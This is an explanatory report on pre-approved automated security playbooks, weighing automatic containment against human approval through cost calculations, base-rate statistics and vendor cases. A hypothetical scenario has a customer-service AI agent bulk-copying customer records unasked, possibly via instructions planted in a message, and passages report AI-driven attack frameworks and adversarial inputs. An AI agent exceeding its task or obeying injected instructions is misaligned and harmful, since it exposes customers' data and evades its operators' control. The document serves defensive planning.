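# Pre-authorised playbooks for automated incident response, and threats that fit no category

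## How a pre-authorised response playbook works

A pre-authorised response playbook is a procedure that software carries out against a computer security threat without asking anyone first, because people with the authority to do so approved it in advance. They approve specific actions under specific conditions, mainly so that the response is fast. For example, a bank's security managers might agree in January that software may lock any staff account that logs in from two continents within an hour. If an account does this at three in the morning in March, the software locks it, and the managers find out when they arrive at work.

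Each playbook belongs to a threat category, such as stolen accounts or ransomware (malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key). People approve a response to the category, and that response makes sense only if whatever later triggers it belongs to that category. But a threat may fit none of the approved categories, or the software may put a threat in the wrong category or mistake harmless activity for a threat.

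### Events, alerts and incidents

Nearly all activity on a computer network is harmless, so incident response distinguishes between events, adverse events and incidents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology guide *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login or a software update. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever its cause, so a power cut counts. The narrower term "incident" covers an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaches or imminently threatens to breach security law or policy.

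Deciding whether an adverse event is an incident usually takes some analysis. The organisation compares what it has observed with criteria it set in advance, and declares an incident if the observations meet them. Handlers then sort the incident by type. The guide's examples are data breach, ransomware, account takeover and denial of service (flooding a service with traffic until it fails). Organisations use types like these as the threat categories for their playbooks.

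An alert comes earlier, when a monitoring tool flags an event that may deserve attention. The practitioner edition of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* calls an alert with no real event behind it a false positive, and a real event that raises no alert a false negative. According to the guide, false positives are the more common problem, because security teams prefer to collect too much data and then struggle to write good rules for it. Staff who receive too many false positives grow tired and miss alerts about real events.

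Containment means keeping an incident from spreading, for instance by disconnecting an infected computer from the network or disabling an account. The next steps are normally eradication, which removes the malware and closes the hole it came through, and then recovery. Software can automate parts of all three, but advance approval matters most for containment, because containment usually cuts people off from something they use.

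### The systems that watch and the systems that act

Playbooks rely mainly on two kinds of software. The first, a SIEM (security information and event management) platform, collects logs from across a network in one place and analyses them. It compares activity with a baseline of normal business, applies rules and filters, and raises an alert when something stands out. Building the baseline takes at least several weeks, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, and if an intruder is already inside the network then, the team may record the intrusion as normal.

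A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform responds to alerts by applying predefined playbooks, which set the actions to take when a specific security event occurs. Some SOAR platforms collect and analyse logs themselves, and many others rely on a separate SIEM. According to the practitioner guidance, these automated actions "do not replace human incident responders", though they can streamline the response. The executive edition of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes the technical challenge as ensuring that the SOAR acts only on actual incidents, and does not act on regular network activity or impede the human responders. A platform that gets this wrong may significantly disrupt the organisation's services.

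The Australian agency wrote the guidance with partners including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA's *Guidance for SIEM and SOAR Implementation*, which announces the documents, describes playbook automation as "automating predefined actions based on detected anomalies". The word "anomalies" is well chosen because the software detects a departure from the usual. Any conclusion that the departure is ransomware, or even an attack, is an inference.

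### One playbook from trigger to escalation

A hypothetical company has 2,000 laptops and one order database, which every sale passes through. Its only approved playbook is for ransomware and isolates any machine that encrypts files quickly.

A playbook starts when a trigger, a predefined condition, is observed. Here, a SIEM rule fires when one machine rewrites more than 300 files in a minute and the new contents look random, as encrypted data does.

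When the SOAR platform receives the alert, it checks three further conditions before acting. The machine must belong to the company, it must still be online, and the rewriting must still be going on. If any check fails, the platform leaves the alert for an analyst. Otherwise, it instructs the security software on the machine to cut every network connection except the one to the security team's console. This isolation stops malware on the machine from reaching shared drives or other computers, but the malware can still encrypt files on the machine itself.

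The platform then verifies that the machine is disconnected by checking that no traffic is coming from it. This check is needed because a command can go through without having its effect, for instance when a laptop has a second network connection that the command did not cover. The platform also records what it changed so that an analyst can roll it back, reconnecting the machine once it is clean, or straight away if the alert was mistaken. Rollback can't recover the hours of work lost while the machine was disconnected.

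The last stage is escalation, which means passing a decision from the system to a person with the authority to make it. The platform pages the on-call analyst if the isolation failed. It also does so if the isolation worked, since somebody must then decide what to do with the machine. (Nelson and colleagues use the word differently. For them escalation generally adds resources or time to a response, and "elevation" brings in a higher level of management.)

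### The same playbook as a file

Many organisations write all this down as a page of instructions for staff, but software needs a stricter format. *On the Integration of Course of Action Playbooks* (Mavroeidis, Eis and colleagues, 2021) explains that executable playbooks used to depend on each vendor's proprietary technology, so organisations could not readily share or compare them. CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations) is an open standard intended to fix that. The standards body OASIS published version 1.0 in 2021 and version 2.0 in November 2023.

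In OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, a playbook is a structured text file built around a workflow, a set of steps that can each specify the next one. The eight kinds of step are start, end, action, a call to another playbook, parallel branches, an if-condition, a while-loop, and a switch that picks one of several branches based on a variable's value. The smallest valid playbook has a start, an action (or a call to another playbook) and an end. The stages of the ransomware playbook translate roughly into these steps as follows.

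| Stage | How CACAO 2.0 can express it |
|---|---|
| Trigger | No dedicated field; a start step marks where the workflow begins |
| Condition check | An if-condition step, with one branch for true and an optional branch for false |
| Action | An action step that lists the commands, the agent that runs them and the targets |
| Verification | A second action step that queries the machine, then an if-condition on the answer |
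| Rollback | Further action steps that the author writes to reverse the earlier ones |
| Escalation | An action step with a "manual" command, meaning an instruction for a person |

A playbook's author can name a step to run if another step fails. A step counts as failed if it has a timeout and does not finish in time. Timeouts are set in milliseconds, and the standard's default value for the timeout variable is 60,000, or one minute. If the author named no step for the failure, the playbook's general exception handler takes over, provided that the author defined one.

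The playbook's author or the vendor makes several choices that are important for safety. OASIS lets each implementation determine whether a step has succeeded, so "success" on one product may mean only that the firewall acknowledged a command. The false branch of an if-condition is optional, and in OASIS's own example without one, the workflow continues to the next step. If the company's engineers had omitted that branch and the next step were the end, a failed check could close the playbook without alerting anyone.

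The switch step has an optional "default" case for values that match none of the listed ones. This is the closest the workflow comes to handling the unforeseen, and an author could use it to call a person. But it applies only once a playbook is running. If an event triggers no playbook, what happens to it depends on how the organisation has set up the platform around the playbooks.

### What people approve in advance

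An approval that someone can check afterwards needs at least six things: a category, conditions, permitted actions, targets, exclusions and an expiry date. The invented company's approval covers ransomware, and its conditions are the 300-file rule and the checks that follow it. It permits only isolation, so the platform may not wipe a disk or delete an account. The targets are all machines on the network. Exclusions are machines or accounts that the playbook must leave alone. The company has listed none, which is easy to overlook when almost every machine it owns is a laptop. The approval lapses on its expiry date unless someone renews it.

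CACAO can record part of this. A playbook can specify its targets and the dates between which it is valid. Its creator can revoke it, and revocation is permanent. OASIS also defines an impact score from 1 to 100 for the effect that running the playbook might have on the organisation, separate from the threat that triggered it. A playbook that only investigates could score 1, and one that moves laptops to a quarantine network would score higher. But the score applies to the whole playbook, so the company's ransomware playbook has the same score whether it isolates a laptop or the order database.

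The standard has no dedicated field for who approved a playbook. It requires an identifier for the creator, and it supports digital signatures, which show that nobody has altered the file since it was signed. An organisation could treat a signature as approval, but that would be its own convention. The gap matters because OASIS expects most playbooks from outside to need some modification before they run in a new environment, so the version that somebody reviewed may differ from the version that runs.

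The record of approval therefore has to be kept elsewhere, most naturally in the organisation's incident response policy. Nelson and colleagues say such a policy usually lists the roles with authority to confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment, and note that senior leaders may keep the decision on high-impact steps such as shutting down a critical service. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends involving several kinds of specialist before any automated response runs. Security professionals identify which parts of the response to automate, and platform engineers design the automation. Developers assess how it may affect in-house products, and lawyers or compliance staff consider the regulatory consequences. An owner of the order database, if consulted, would probably have asked for an exclusion.

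Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider authorising their internet or cloud provider to automatically contain certain types of incident, such as large denial-of-service attacks. They also recommend that human handlers still be able to choose containment actions themselves, instead of or in addition to the automated ones.

The approval's expiry date does not determine how long each containment measure lasts. Every isolation a playbook performs may have to end within hours, even if the playbook itself is valid for a year. Nelson and colleagues distinguish an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours, a temporary one with a limit of two weeks, and a permanent solution. CACAO's description of mitigation playbooks, which include quarantine, also assumes that the organisation reverses the quarantine after fixing the underlying problem.

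IT departments have long had a similar arrangement for routine work. In IT service management, a "standard change" is a low-risk, well-understood alteration, such as installing a common program on a laptop, which the organisation approves once as a type so that staff don't need permission each time. A person normally requests a standard change and knows why it is needed, whereas a playbook starts when a sensor reports a pattern. An attacker may have helped produce that pattern, or may have avoided it to keep the playbook from starting.

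### Three decisions in one

A playbook run involves three decisions, although it can look like one, and each can go wrong separately.

When an alert fires, the SIEM rule classifies the event using whatever evidence the logs contain. That classification is a factual claim and may be false.

People decide in advance which actions the system may take and under what conditions. For example, they may allow it to isolate a machine if the event is ransomware. This permission doesn't establish whether any particular event is ransomware.

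A human handler who has permission to disconnect a server can still judge whether to disconnect that particular machine now, and may wait ten minutes for a large batch of orders to finish. The company's playbook doesn't include such a pause. The system acts as soon as the conditions are met, so in practice the permission works as an instruction.

OpenC2 (Open Command and Control) is a standard language in which one machine tells another to take a defensive action. Each command pairs an action, such as "deny", with a target, such as a network address. OASIS's *Open Command and Control (OpenC2) Language Specification Version 1.0* (2019) places sensing, analytics and the selection of a course of action outside its scope. The architecture document that OASIS published in 2022 lists the language's assumptions: other systems have detected the event, a person or system has decided to act, the action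 is warranted, and both sender and receiver are properly authorised. This is a reasonable design for a command language, but it means that a valid command can rest on a mistaken classification and the receiving device will still carry it out.

The distinction helps a company decide what to fix after a bad isolation. The log entry "authorised action completed" can be accurate even if there was never any ransomware. In that case, the company needs to fix the detection rule. If the ransomware was real but the isolation did more harm than good, a better detection rule would not help, and the company would need to revise what it approved or add a check before the action.

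### Three events and four outcomes

Suppose three things happen at the company in one week.

Event A is real ransomware. A salesman opens an attachment, and malware begins to encrypt the files on his laptop. The rule fires within a minute or so, and the playbook isolates the laptop.

Event B is a legitimate backup job. An administrator has changed the nightly backup on the order database's server so that it writes encrypted copies over the old ones, hundreds of files a minute. In the logs this looks the same as Event A. The playbook isolates the server, and the company can no longer take orders. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a poorly configured or maintained platform can fail in this way, mistaking regular behaviour for an incident and isolating it.

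Event C involves an AI agent, which is software built on a language model that carries out tasks by operating other programs. The company uses the agent to answer customers' questions, and it works through a service account, an account that belongs to a program instead of a person. On Thursday that account starts to copy customer records in bulk through an approved export tool, though nobody asked for the copies. In the first hour, nobody knows whether an outsider stole the credentials or planted instructions in a customer's message, or whether the agent misread its task. No playbook starts, because the account is valid, the tool is legitimate and nothing is encrypting files. Human intruders pose a similar difficulty when they "live off the land", which means using tools that are already installed. The Australian guidance says such activity is difficult to identify and prevent, and that a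 well-implemented SIEM or SOAR can help by flagging deviations from the baseline. Even if Event C were flagged, the alert would have no approved response.

Leaving aside the vast number of harmless events that rightly trigger nothing, there are four possible outcomes:

- Right match. The event belongs to the category and the approved action suits it, as with Event A on the laptop.
- False match. The system places an event in a category to which it does not belong, and the wrong playbook runs. Event B is a harmless case, though a real attack of a different kind can also produce a false match.
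- No match. A real threat meets the conditions of no approved playbook, and the system takes no containment action. This is Event C.
- Right match with an unsuitable action. Had the ransomware of Event A struck the order database's server, the classification would have been correct and the isolation permitted. Sales would have stopped, and the malware would have gone on encrypting the order records on the isolated machine.

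Event C is an out-of-category threat, a real threat that no approved playbook covers. The ransomware on the database server fits its category, but the approved action suits a laptop, not the machine that handles every order.

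## The case for approving responses to known threats in advance

People who favour approving responses in advance by threat category argue that the right response to a familiar threat is easier to judge beforehand than in the middle of an attack. They also argue that waiting for approval during an attack leads to greater losses, on average, than an occasional mistake would.

### Deciding before the attack

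When the invented company's managers approved the ransomware playbook, they had time to ask what a day without a laptop would cost, try the isolation command on a spare machine and consult a lawyer. An analyst whose phone wakes her at three in the morning has only a few minutes to make the same decision about whether to isolate a laptop that is encrypting files, and she has nobody to consult.

A pause for approval helps only if the analyst might learn something during it that changes her decision. With familiar ransomware, she would check that the machine belongs to the company, that it is online and that the ransomware is still encrypting files. The playbook already runs those checks. If she would always approve isolating the machine when they pass, asking her only delays the response.

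*Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, a practitioner's published example, shows how much people can settle in advance. The software isolates a computer only if there is a high-confidence alert, a file has a "malicious" count above 10 in Google's threat intelligence service, and the computer is not on a list of essential servers, such as domain controllers (the servers that check everyone's logins). If the computer is tagged "production" or "high value", an analyst must approve the isolation first. The document calls for regular reviews, such as every quarter, and an immediate review after any automated action that does unintended harm. Calm review should also catch drafting errors like the one in this document, where a trigger condition begins with "AND/OR" under a heading that requires all the conditions to hold, so an engineer would have to guess whether it is optional.

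### When to act and when to ask

The second claim is about costs, and a short calculation makes it precise. It needs four quantities:

- p, the probability that the alert is a real attack
- h, the harm the attack does per minute
- t, the minutes until a person decides
- D, the cost of disrupting innocent activity

If the system waits and the attack is real, the company suffers h for each of t minutes. If the alert is false, waiting costs nothing. The average cost of waiting is therefore p·h·t. If the system acts at once and the attack is real, the harm stops there. If the alert is false, which has probability 1 − p, the company pays D for nothing. The average cost of acting is (1 − p)·D. The system should act at once when

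p·h·t > (1 − p)·D

Suppose that p is 0.8, h is £200 a minute and t is 30 minutes. Waiting costs an average of 0.8 × 200 × 30, or £4,800. Wrongly isolating a laptop costs £400, so the average cost of acting is 0.2 × 400, or £80, and the system should act without waiting. Wrongly isolating the order database costs £100,000, which raises the average cost of acting to £20,000, so the system should ask for approval first.

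By the same inequality, acting has the lower expected loss once p exceeds D ÷ (D + h·t) or, equivalently, once t exceeds (1 − p)·D ÷ (p·h).

| | Laptop | Order database |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of waiting 30 minutes | £4,800 | £4,800 |
| Average cost of acting at once | £80 | £20,000 |
| Probability above which acting is cheaper | about 6% | about 94% |
| Delay above which acting is cheaper | 30 seconds | 2 hours 5 minutes |

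The decision to isolate the laptop hardly depends on the inputs, and the company could be badly wrong about p and still be right to isolate it. For the database, the decision depends on whether someone with the authority to approve isolation can be reached. If the only such person is on a long flight, isolating the database without approval becomes the better choice.

The example uses the same h for both machines to keep the sums simple. An attack on the database would probably do more harm per minute, and if that harm exceeds about £833 a minute, the system should isolate the database too.

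### What the calculation assumes

The largest assumption is that containment stops all further harm. The isolated machine's own files stay exposed, though, and an attacker may already be on another machine. If isolation prevents only half the harm, the benefit for the laptop falls from £4,800 to £2,400, which is still far more than £80. But weaker measures may prevent very little. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*, relays the security vendor CrowdStrike's account of an intrusion at an Argentine healthcare organisation. Firewalls or access controls worked as intended and blocked an attacking AI agent's first attempt, but they did not contain the agent. Twenty-nine seconds later it tried another route to the domain controller, through a database, and 17 minutes after that it had extracted five password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker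 may be able to crack or reuse).

The calculation also assumes that harm builds at a steady rate, h, whereas real attacks do damage in jumps. Half an hour's delay may do almost no harm if the intruder is still looking around, but a great deal if he reaches the backups in that time. D is not fixed either, since the disruption lasts until somebody reverses it. A laptop that IT reconnects within the hour causes less disruption than one that stays offline over a weekend.

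A further assumption is that the person, once reached, decides correctly and would have contained a real attack in the same way. The formula therefore leaves out disruption when the attack is real, because the laptop would have gone offline anyway half an hour later. This may be false for the order database, where an analyst might have found a gentler measure that kept sales running. In that case, automatic isolation costs money even when the alert is right.

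Finally, the formula treats each alert separately. If a faulty update makes the ransomware rule fire on all 2,000 laptops in one morning, the cost is £800,000 at £400 each, and probably more, because no colleague has a working machine to lend. A value of p estimated from ordinary weeks does not account for such an event.

### How fast attacks move

The case for acting at once is stronger when an attack can do more harm before a person decides how to respond. Official evidence that attacks are getting faster is recent and includes few numbers. On 30 November 2026, CISA warned about agentic offensive frameworks, which are tools that use language models to automate stages of an attack. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA had responded to many incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical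 infrastructure, though it gave no count.

CISA believes the frameworks increase the speed and scale of attacks but leave attackers' techniques and targets unchanged. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre appears to agree, judging by the title of its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. If they are right, defenders have less time to ask for approval, but the categories they approved in advance should still fit. In advice reported by MeriTalk, CISA tells organisations to designate people with authority to contain an attack and to rehearse their response plans, but does not go as far as recommending automatic containment. Designating people is also a form of advance approval, given to a person instead of to software, and it shortens t because nobody has to search for someone senior enough to say yes.

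The FBI had issued its own alert on 13 November about ARTEX, one of these frameworks. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. That figure cannot be used as t, because the FBI measured from when the attacker picked a target, possibly long before any alert.

Figures in minutes come mostly from vendors, who sell detection and response and so benefit from alarming numbers. They usually measure breakout time, the time between an attacker's first access and lateral movement to another machine. TechRadar's *‘This is an AI arms race’* reports that CrowdStrike's average for 2025 was 29 minutes and its fastest case took 27 seconds. The average was 84 minutes in 2022, according to Palmer (2026), in *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy*. Infosecurity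 Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* reports that ReliaQuest, another vendor, found an average of 34 minutes among its own customers in 2025 and a fastest case of four minutes. The two vendors have different customers but both found an average of about half an hour, which is some reason to believe it. At that speed, an analyst who decides after 30 minutes, as in the example, decides at about the time a typical intruder reaches a second machine.

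Mandiant, Google's incident response business, found that the median time between a first break-in and the hand-over of access to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. However, Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports that hand-overs occurred in only 9% of the investigations, and that the first group now commonly installs the second group's malware itself, so there is often no sale to wait for. In one case, the second group's first hands-on activity came about 70 minutes after the infection.

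In Mandiant's data, the median intrusion in 2025 lasted 14 days before discovery, up from 11 the year before. Organisations that found the intruder themselves took about nine days. A pre-approved playbook does nothing during those days. It saves minutes between the alert and the decision, which matter more if the alert comes as ransomware starts than if the intruder has already been copying files unnoticed for a week.

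Those minutes can add up to an hour or more. Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that "The decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour." In the example, an hour's delay costs £9,600, less than the £20,000 average cost of isolating the database, so that delay alone does not justify automation there. Roth concludes instead that organisations should expose fewer systems to attack.

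The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, comes closer to endorsing advance approval. Its draft briefing, which draws on a meeting of more than 800 security chiefs, lists approval chains that still require human sign-off among the hardest gaps in defence, according to Help Net Security. The Alliance also asks business leaders to choose which decisions they can delegate to agents. It warns those who rely on playbooks that agents can strike several sites within moments of each other, and that SOAR and logging tools may slow down or fail under the load, according to Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks*.

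### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

Automatic attack disruption is a feature of Microsoft Defender, a suite of security products for computers, user accounts, email and online applications. Microsoft's engineers, not the customer's, decide which patterns count as an attack and how the software responds. The customer approves these responses largely by meeting the prerequisites and leaving the feature on. According to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*, an organisation that wants to opt out entirely has to open a support case and briefly explain why.

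A simple playbook starts from one alert, whereas Defender first combines signals from several sources into a single incident. A suspicious email, an odd login and a strange command on a laptop might each be harmless, but together they are much harder to explain innocently if they involve the same employee within ten minutes. Defender identifies the devices and accounts the attacker controls, then contains them. Microsoft uses several kinds of machine learning for this, including decision trees, neural networks and small language models.

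The software acts only when its confidence is high. Microsoft defines high confidence in terms of precision, the share of a detector's hits that are real attacks, and reports precision of 99% or higher for containment actions, based on data from live systems. New detectors first run in audit mode, so engineers can see their hits before the detectors can contain anything. Microsoft then releases them to customers gradually.

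Precision is p in the formula. At 0.99, with the other figures unchanged, waiting costs £5,940 and isolating the order database costs £1,000 on average. The company would have to put the cost of a wrong isolation above £594,000 for asking first to be cheaper. This result depends heavily on the 99%, which is the vendor's own figure and is partly based on its own experts' classification of incidents. The figure also covers detectors across Microsoft's customers, and one company with an unusual backup system may see more mistakes. It does not count attacks that the detectors miss.

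The main actions differ in how much they disrupt:

- Contain user: Defender blocks a suspect account's activity on protected devices but leaves the account enabled in the organisation's login directory.
- Disable user: Defender suspends the account in the directory itself.
- Contain device: Defender blocks communication with a suspicious device. If Defender doesn't manage the device, it blocks the device's network address.
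- Isolate device: Defender cuts a compromised device off from most network traffic, apart from required security services, for a limited time.

For critical machines, Microsoft describes narrower blocking that aims to stop the attack from spreading without halting work. Automatic isolation, a newer addition, covers only workstations so far, according to Microsoft's announcement. This fits the formula, since mistakes do the least harm on workstations.

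The announcement includes a timed case at QNET, a direct-selling company. An employee had opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more malware. At 09:23:20 two detection engines raised alerts within the same second. At 09:25:02 Defender decided to isolate the computer. It began 14 seconds later and finished at 09:25:28. The sequence took 128 seconds, 102 of them before the decision. At £200 a minute, this delay also costs the company £340 if the attack is real, but the analysis gives it a higher p.

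Microsoft saw no further malicious activity on the computer and suggests that waiting for human approval might have let the attacker steal credentials. That is plausible but unproven, because nobody knows what the malware would have done in the next half-hour. Microsoft, the vendor, also chose the case, and we can't tell from one success how often the system isolates the wrong computer.

### Exclusions and reversal

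Customers can exclude particular accounts, network addresses and groups of devices from automatic containment. To exempt a device group, they must set its automation level to "No automated response". Microsoft's configuration guide states that attack disruption still runs without manual approval at the three "Semi" levels between full automation and none. The approval in names such as "Semi - require approval for all folders" applies to clean-up actions on files, although an administrator might reasonably expect Defender to ask before containing a device too. "No automated response" also switches off automated investigation for the group, so the order database's owner would lose some detection work by choosing it.

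Microsoft advises against exclusions because they weaken protection against serious attacks. In a post about protecting critical machines, it also argues that an alert on one is more likely to be real because fewer harmless events occur there. If so, p is highest on the machines where a mistake does the most harm, though this would not have been true on the night of the invented company's backup job.

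Staff can reverse every automatic action. An analyst opens the incident, selects the device or account and releases it. Microsoft warns that releasing it too early could let the attacker resume, and tells staff to finish the investigation first. Reversal therefore only partly limits the harm of a mistake, because the employee stays locked out while somebody establishes that the alert was false. Automatic isolation also expires, so a forgotten case doesn't leave a machine offline indefinitely.

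Other software can undo containment by accident. Some organisations run a script that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account. Microsoft points out that during an attack, such a script could re-enable an account that attack disruption had just disabled.

### Pre-approved containment in service contracts

Many organisations have no analyst on duty at night and pay a managed security provider to watch their network. The provider's staff see the alert first, but the machines belong to the client, so the two have to agree beforehand what the provider may do without asking. The agreement needs the same elements as any other advance approval, and should also name the person to phone about everything else. The invented company might let its provider isolate any laptop and inform the company afterwards, but require a call before anyone touches the order database.

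Without such a clause, t grows because the provider's analyst, after confirming the alert, has to phone the client, and whoever answers has to find a manager with the authority to decide. ReliaQuest claims an average containment time of four minutes with automation and 16 hours without, according to Infosecurity Magazine. ReliaQuest sells the automation, and the gap may partly reflect which cases and customers use it, so the figures are weak evidence of how much time automation saves. But 16 hours is far beyond the roughly two hours at which isolating even the order database became the cheaper choice.

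The contract also affects who pays for mistakes. If clients judge a provider by the attacks it misses and it owes nothing for outages it causes, it has reason to isolate systems too readily, whereas a provider liable for every outage has reason to phone the client too often. The client knows best what an hour without the order database costs, so it makes sense for the client to write the exclusions. It should also tell the provider about changes such as a new backup job, which the provider's staff can't otherwise recognise as harmless.

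### Checking the probability against past cases

One objection is that the 0.8 used for p is only an estimate, which makes the £4,800 an estimate too. The 0.8 is also likely to be too high, because harmless events vastly outnumber attacks, so even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms.

For familiar threats, people can check the estimate against past alerts. Suppose the company and its supplier find 50 past alerts from the ransomware rule, of which 40 were real. The estimate of p is then 0.8, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. This is imprecise but good enough for both decisions, because the laptop's threshold (about 6%) and the database's (about 94%) both fall outside the interval. More records would matter only for a machine whose threshold fell inside it.

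Checking a claim of 99% takes much more evidence. A company would need roughly 300 alerts without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, and few companies see that many real attacks of one kind. A vendor with many customers can pool their cases, which is an argument for a shared system such as Microsoft's. Either way, the check works only while future alerts resemble past ones. Somebody also has to keep checking whether each automatic isolation was a response to a real attack, because otherwise the record stops growing once the automation starts.

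This reply doesn't work for unfamiliar threats. When the company's AI agent began to copy customer records, there were no earlier cases to count, so any value of p would have been a guess that nobody could check. The harm per minute was just as uncertain, because nobody knew who was receiving the copies, if anyone was. An unfamiliar attack that happens to set off the ransomware rule is worse in one respect, because the platform would use a value of p estimated from 50 ransomware alerts, none of which was an attack of its kind.

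## The case for a human decision before each disruptive action

Advance approval covers incidents that have not happened yet. When the invented company's managers approved the ransomware playbook, they could not have considered the order database's new backup job, because nobody had written it. People who want a human decision before each disruptive action argue that deciding whether to cut off a machine requires facts about that machine on the night of the incident, which the approver did not have.

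Tighter conditions would help somewhat. If the company added a check for scheduled backups, Event B would no longer trigger the playbook. But somebody has to think of each check beforehand. An analyst who sees the order server rewriting files can phone the administrator and ask about anything that looks odd. She might learn that he changed the backup that afternoon, or that he has no idea what the server is doing, which is just as useful.

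Under this view, software can still gather the evidence and prepare the isolation command, so the analyst only has to say yes or no before any action that would stop someone's work.

### Why most alerts can be false

The statistical argument for asking a human first dates back to at least 2000, when Axelsson published *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small site with a few dozen users whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records contain such traces.

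Suppose a detector flags 99% of the malicious records and, by mistake, 0.1% of the innocent ones. A day's alerts are then:

- true alerts: 20 × 0.99 = 19.8
- false alerts: 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only 19.8 of about 1,020 alerts are real, or roughly 2%. Bayes' theorem gives the general form:

P(attack | alert) = P(attack) · P(alert | attack) ÷ [P(attack) · P(alert | attack) + P(no attack) · P(alert | no attack)]

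The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of assuming that an alert is 99% likely to be real because the detector catches 99% of attacks. This ignores the base rate, which here is 20 in a million. An alert is only 2% likely to be real, and acting at once is cheaper only above about 6%, so the company should not isolate even a laptop without asking a person first.

A better detection rate hardly changes the share of alerts that are real. Axelsson calculated that even perfect detection leaves it at about 2%. Cutting false alarms helps far more. If the detector wrongly flags only one innocent record in 100,000, perfect detection yields 20 true alerts and 10 false ones, so two-thirds are real. At that false-alarm rate, 58% of alerts are real even if the detector misses 30% of malicious records.

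How far Axelsson's calculation applies to a playbook depends on the trigger. His detector classifies every record in the log, whereas a rule that triggers only when 300 files are rewritten in a minute is much more selective, and in the example 40 of its 50 past alerts were real. Axelsson also assumed his intrusion numbers and called them subjective. The calculation still shows that a buyer who knows only a product's detection rate can't tell how often the product will isolate the wrong machine, but it doesn't show that most ransomware alerts are false.

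Combining signals, as Microsoft's attack disruption does, raises the share of alerts that are real. For example, a company could add a second detector with the same error rates as its first and act only when both fire.

| | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 19.8 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Two detectors with unrelated errors | 19.6 | 1 | 95% |
| Two detectors that share a tenth of their false alerts | 19.6 | 100 | 16% |

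The last row shows why some error remains. The backup job rewrites files quickly, its output looks random, and it runs at night from an administrator's account. Three detectors, one for each of these signs, could all mistake the job for an attack. Requiring two detectors to agree also means missing attacks that one would catch. If each independently catches 70% of attacks, both fire on only 49%.

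Human review is also difficult at this volume. At five minutes each, 1,020 alerts a day take 85 hours to review, more than ten analysts' shifts. Axelsson doubted that people would keep checking them. Research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested to him that most would stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false, though nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security. Human review is therefore practical only after software has filtered out most of the false alerts.

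### The Defender fault of January 2023

Microsoft Defender includes attack surface reduction rules, which block behaviour that malware often relies on. One rule stops macros, the small programs inside Office documents, from calling low-level Windows functions. On 13 January 2023 this rule began deleting shortcuts, the icons that open programs from the Start menu and taskbar.

In *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*, Microsoft's account of the incident, Woodgate (2023) attributed the deletions to four updates to Defender's detection data, which contained faulty logic that matched harmless shortcut files. The fault affected only customers who had installed one of those updates and set the rule to block. Microsoft published no total of affected devices.

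AppRiver (2023), a service provider that relayed Microsoft's incident notice, put the start of the incident at 08:51 UTC. Microsoft publicly confirmed the problem later that day and withdrew the rule change about an hour after that, according to Neowin's *Microsoft reminds all it's Friday the 13th as Defender deletes shortcuts* (2023). The deletions stopped, but the missing shortcuts did not come back. Microsoft issued scripts that could recreate them for many of the affected programs, but some users had trouble with these scripts and wrote their own, according to ITPro's *Microsoft releases scripts to restore shortcuts deleted in faulty Windows Defender update*. On 20 January the incident notice still gave the status as "Restoring Service". By 23 January Microsoft had reached version 5.0 of its script.

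The harm to each user was modest, since the programs stayed installed. The incident matters for advance approval because customers had agreed to a rule about macros, and when an update changed what the rule matched, their old agreement covered the new behaviour without anyone asking them. Repairing the damage also took longer than stopping the fault, which shows that an action that takes a second to perform can take more than a week to undo.

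An administrator asked to approve deleting the shortcut to a web browser would surely have refused. But the rule exists to stop malicious code as it runs, and nobody could approve each block in time. Releasing the update to a few machines first would have been a more realistic safeguard. The incident is good evidence that advance approval can cover events the approver never imagined, but weaker evidence that approving each action individually is the remedy.

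A wrong action could do much more harm in some systems than in others. Rik Ferguson of the security vendor Forescout, quoted in Professional Security, warns that a mistaken response in an industrial, medical or public-sector system can cause as much disruption as an attack. He still wants defences that help contain attacks at machine speed, with strong safeguards around what they may do.

### Provoking a response on purpose

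Besides faults and coincidences, an attacker who knows how a system responds can trigger the wrong action deliberately to cause an outage. This can be done without malware. If software locks an account after several wrong passwords, anyone who knows an employee's username can lock her out by typing wrong passwords. With a larger playbook, an intruder could do more damage. Making the order server look infected, for example, would get the company to take its own sales offline.

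*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, mentions a version of this danger in which attackers can craft inputs that make an AI system misclassify what it sees, "leading to incorrect or dangerous responses". The agencies don't describe an actual case or say how often this happens.

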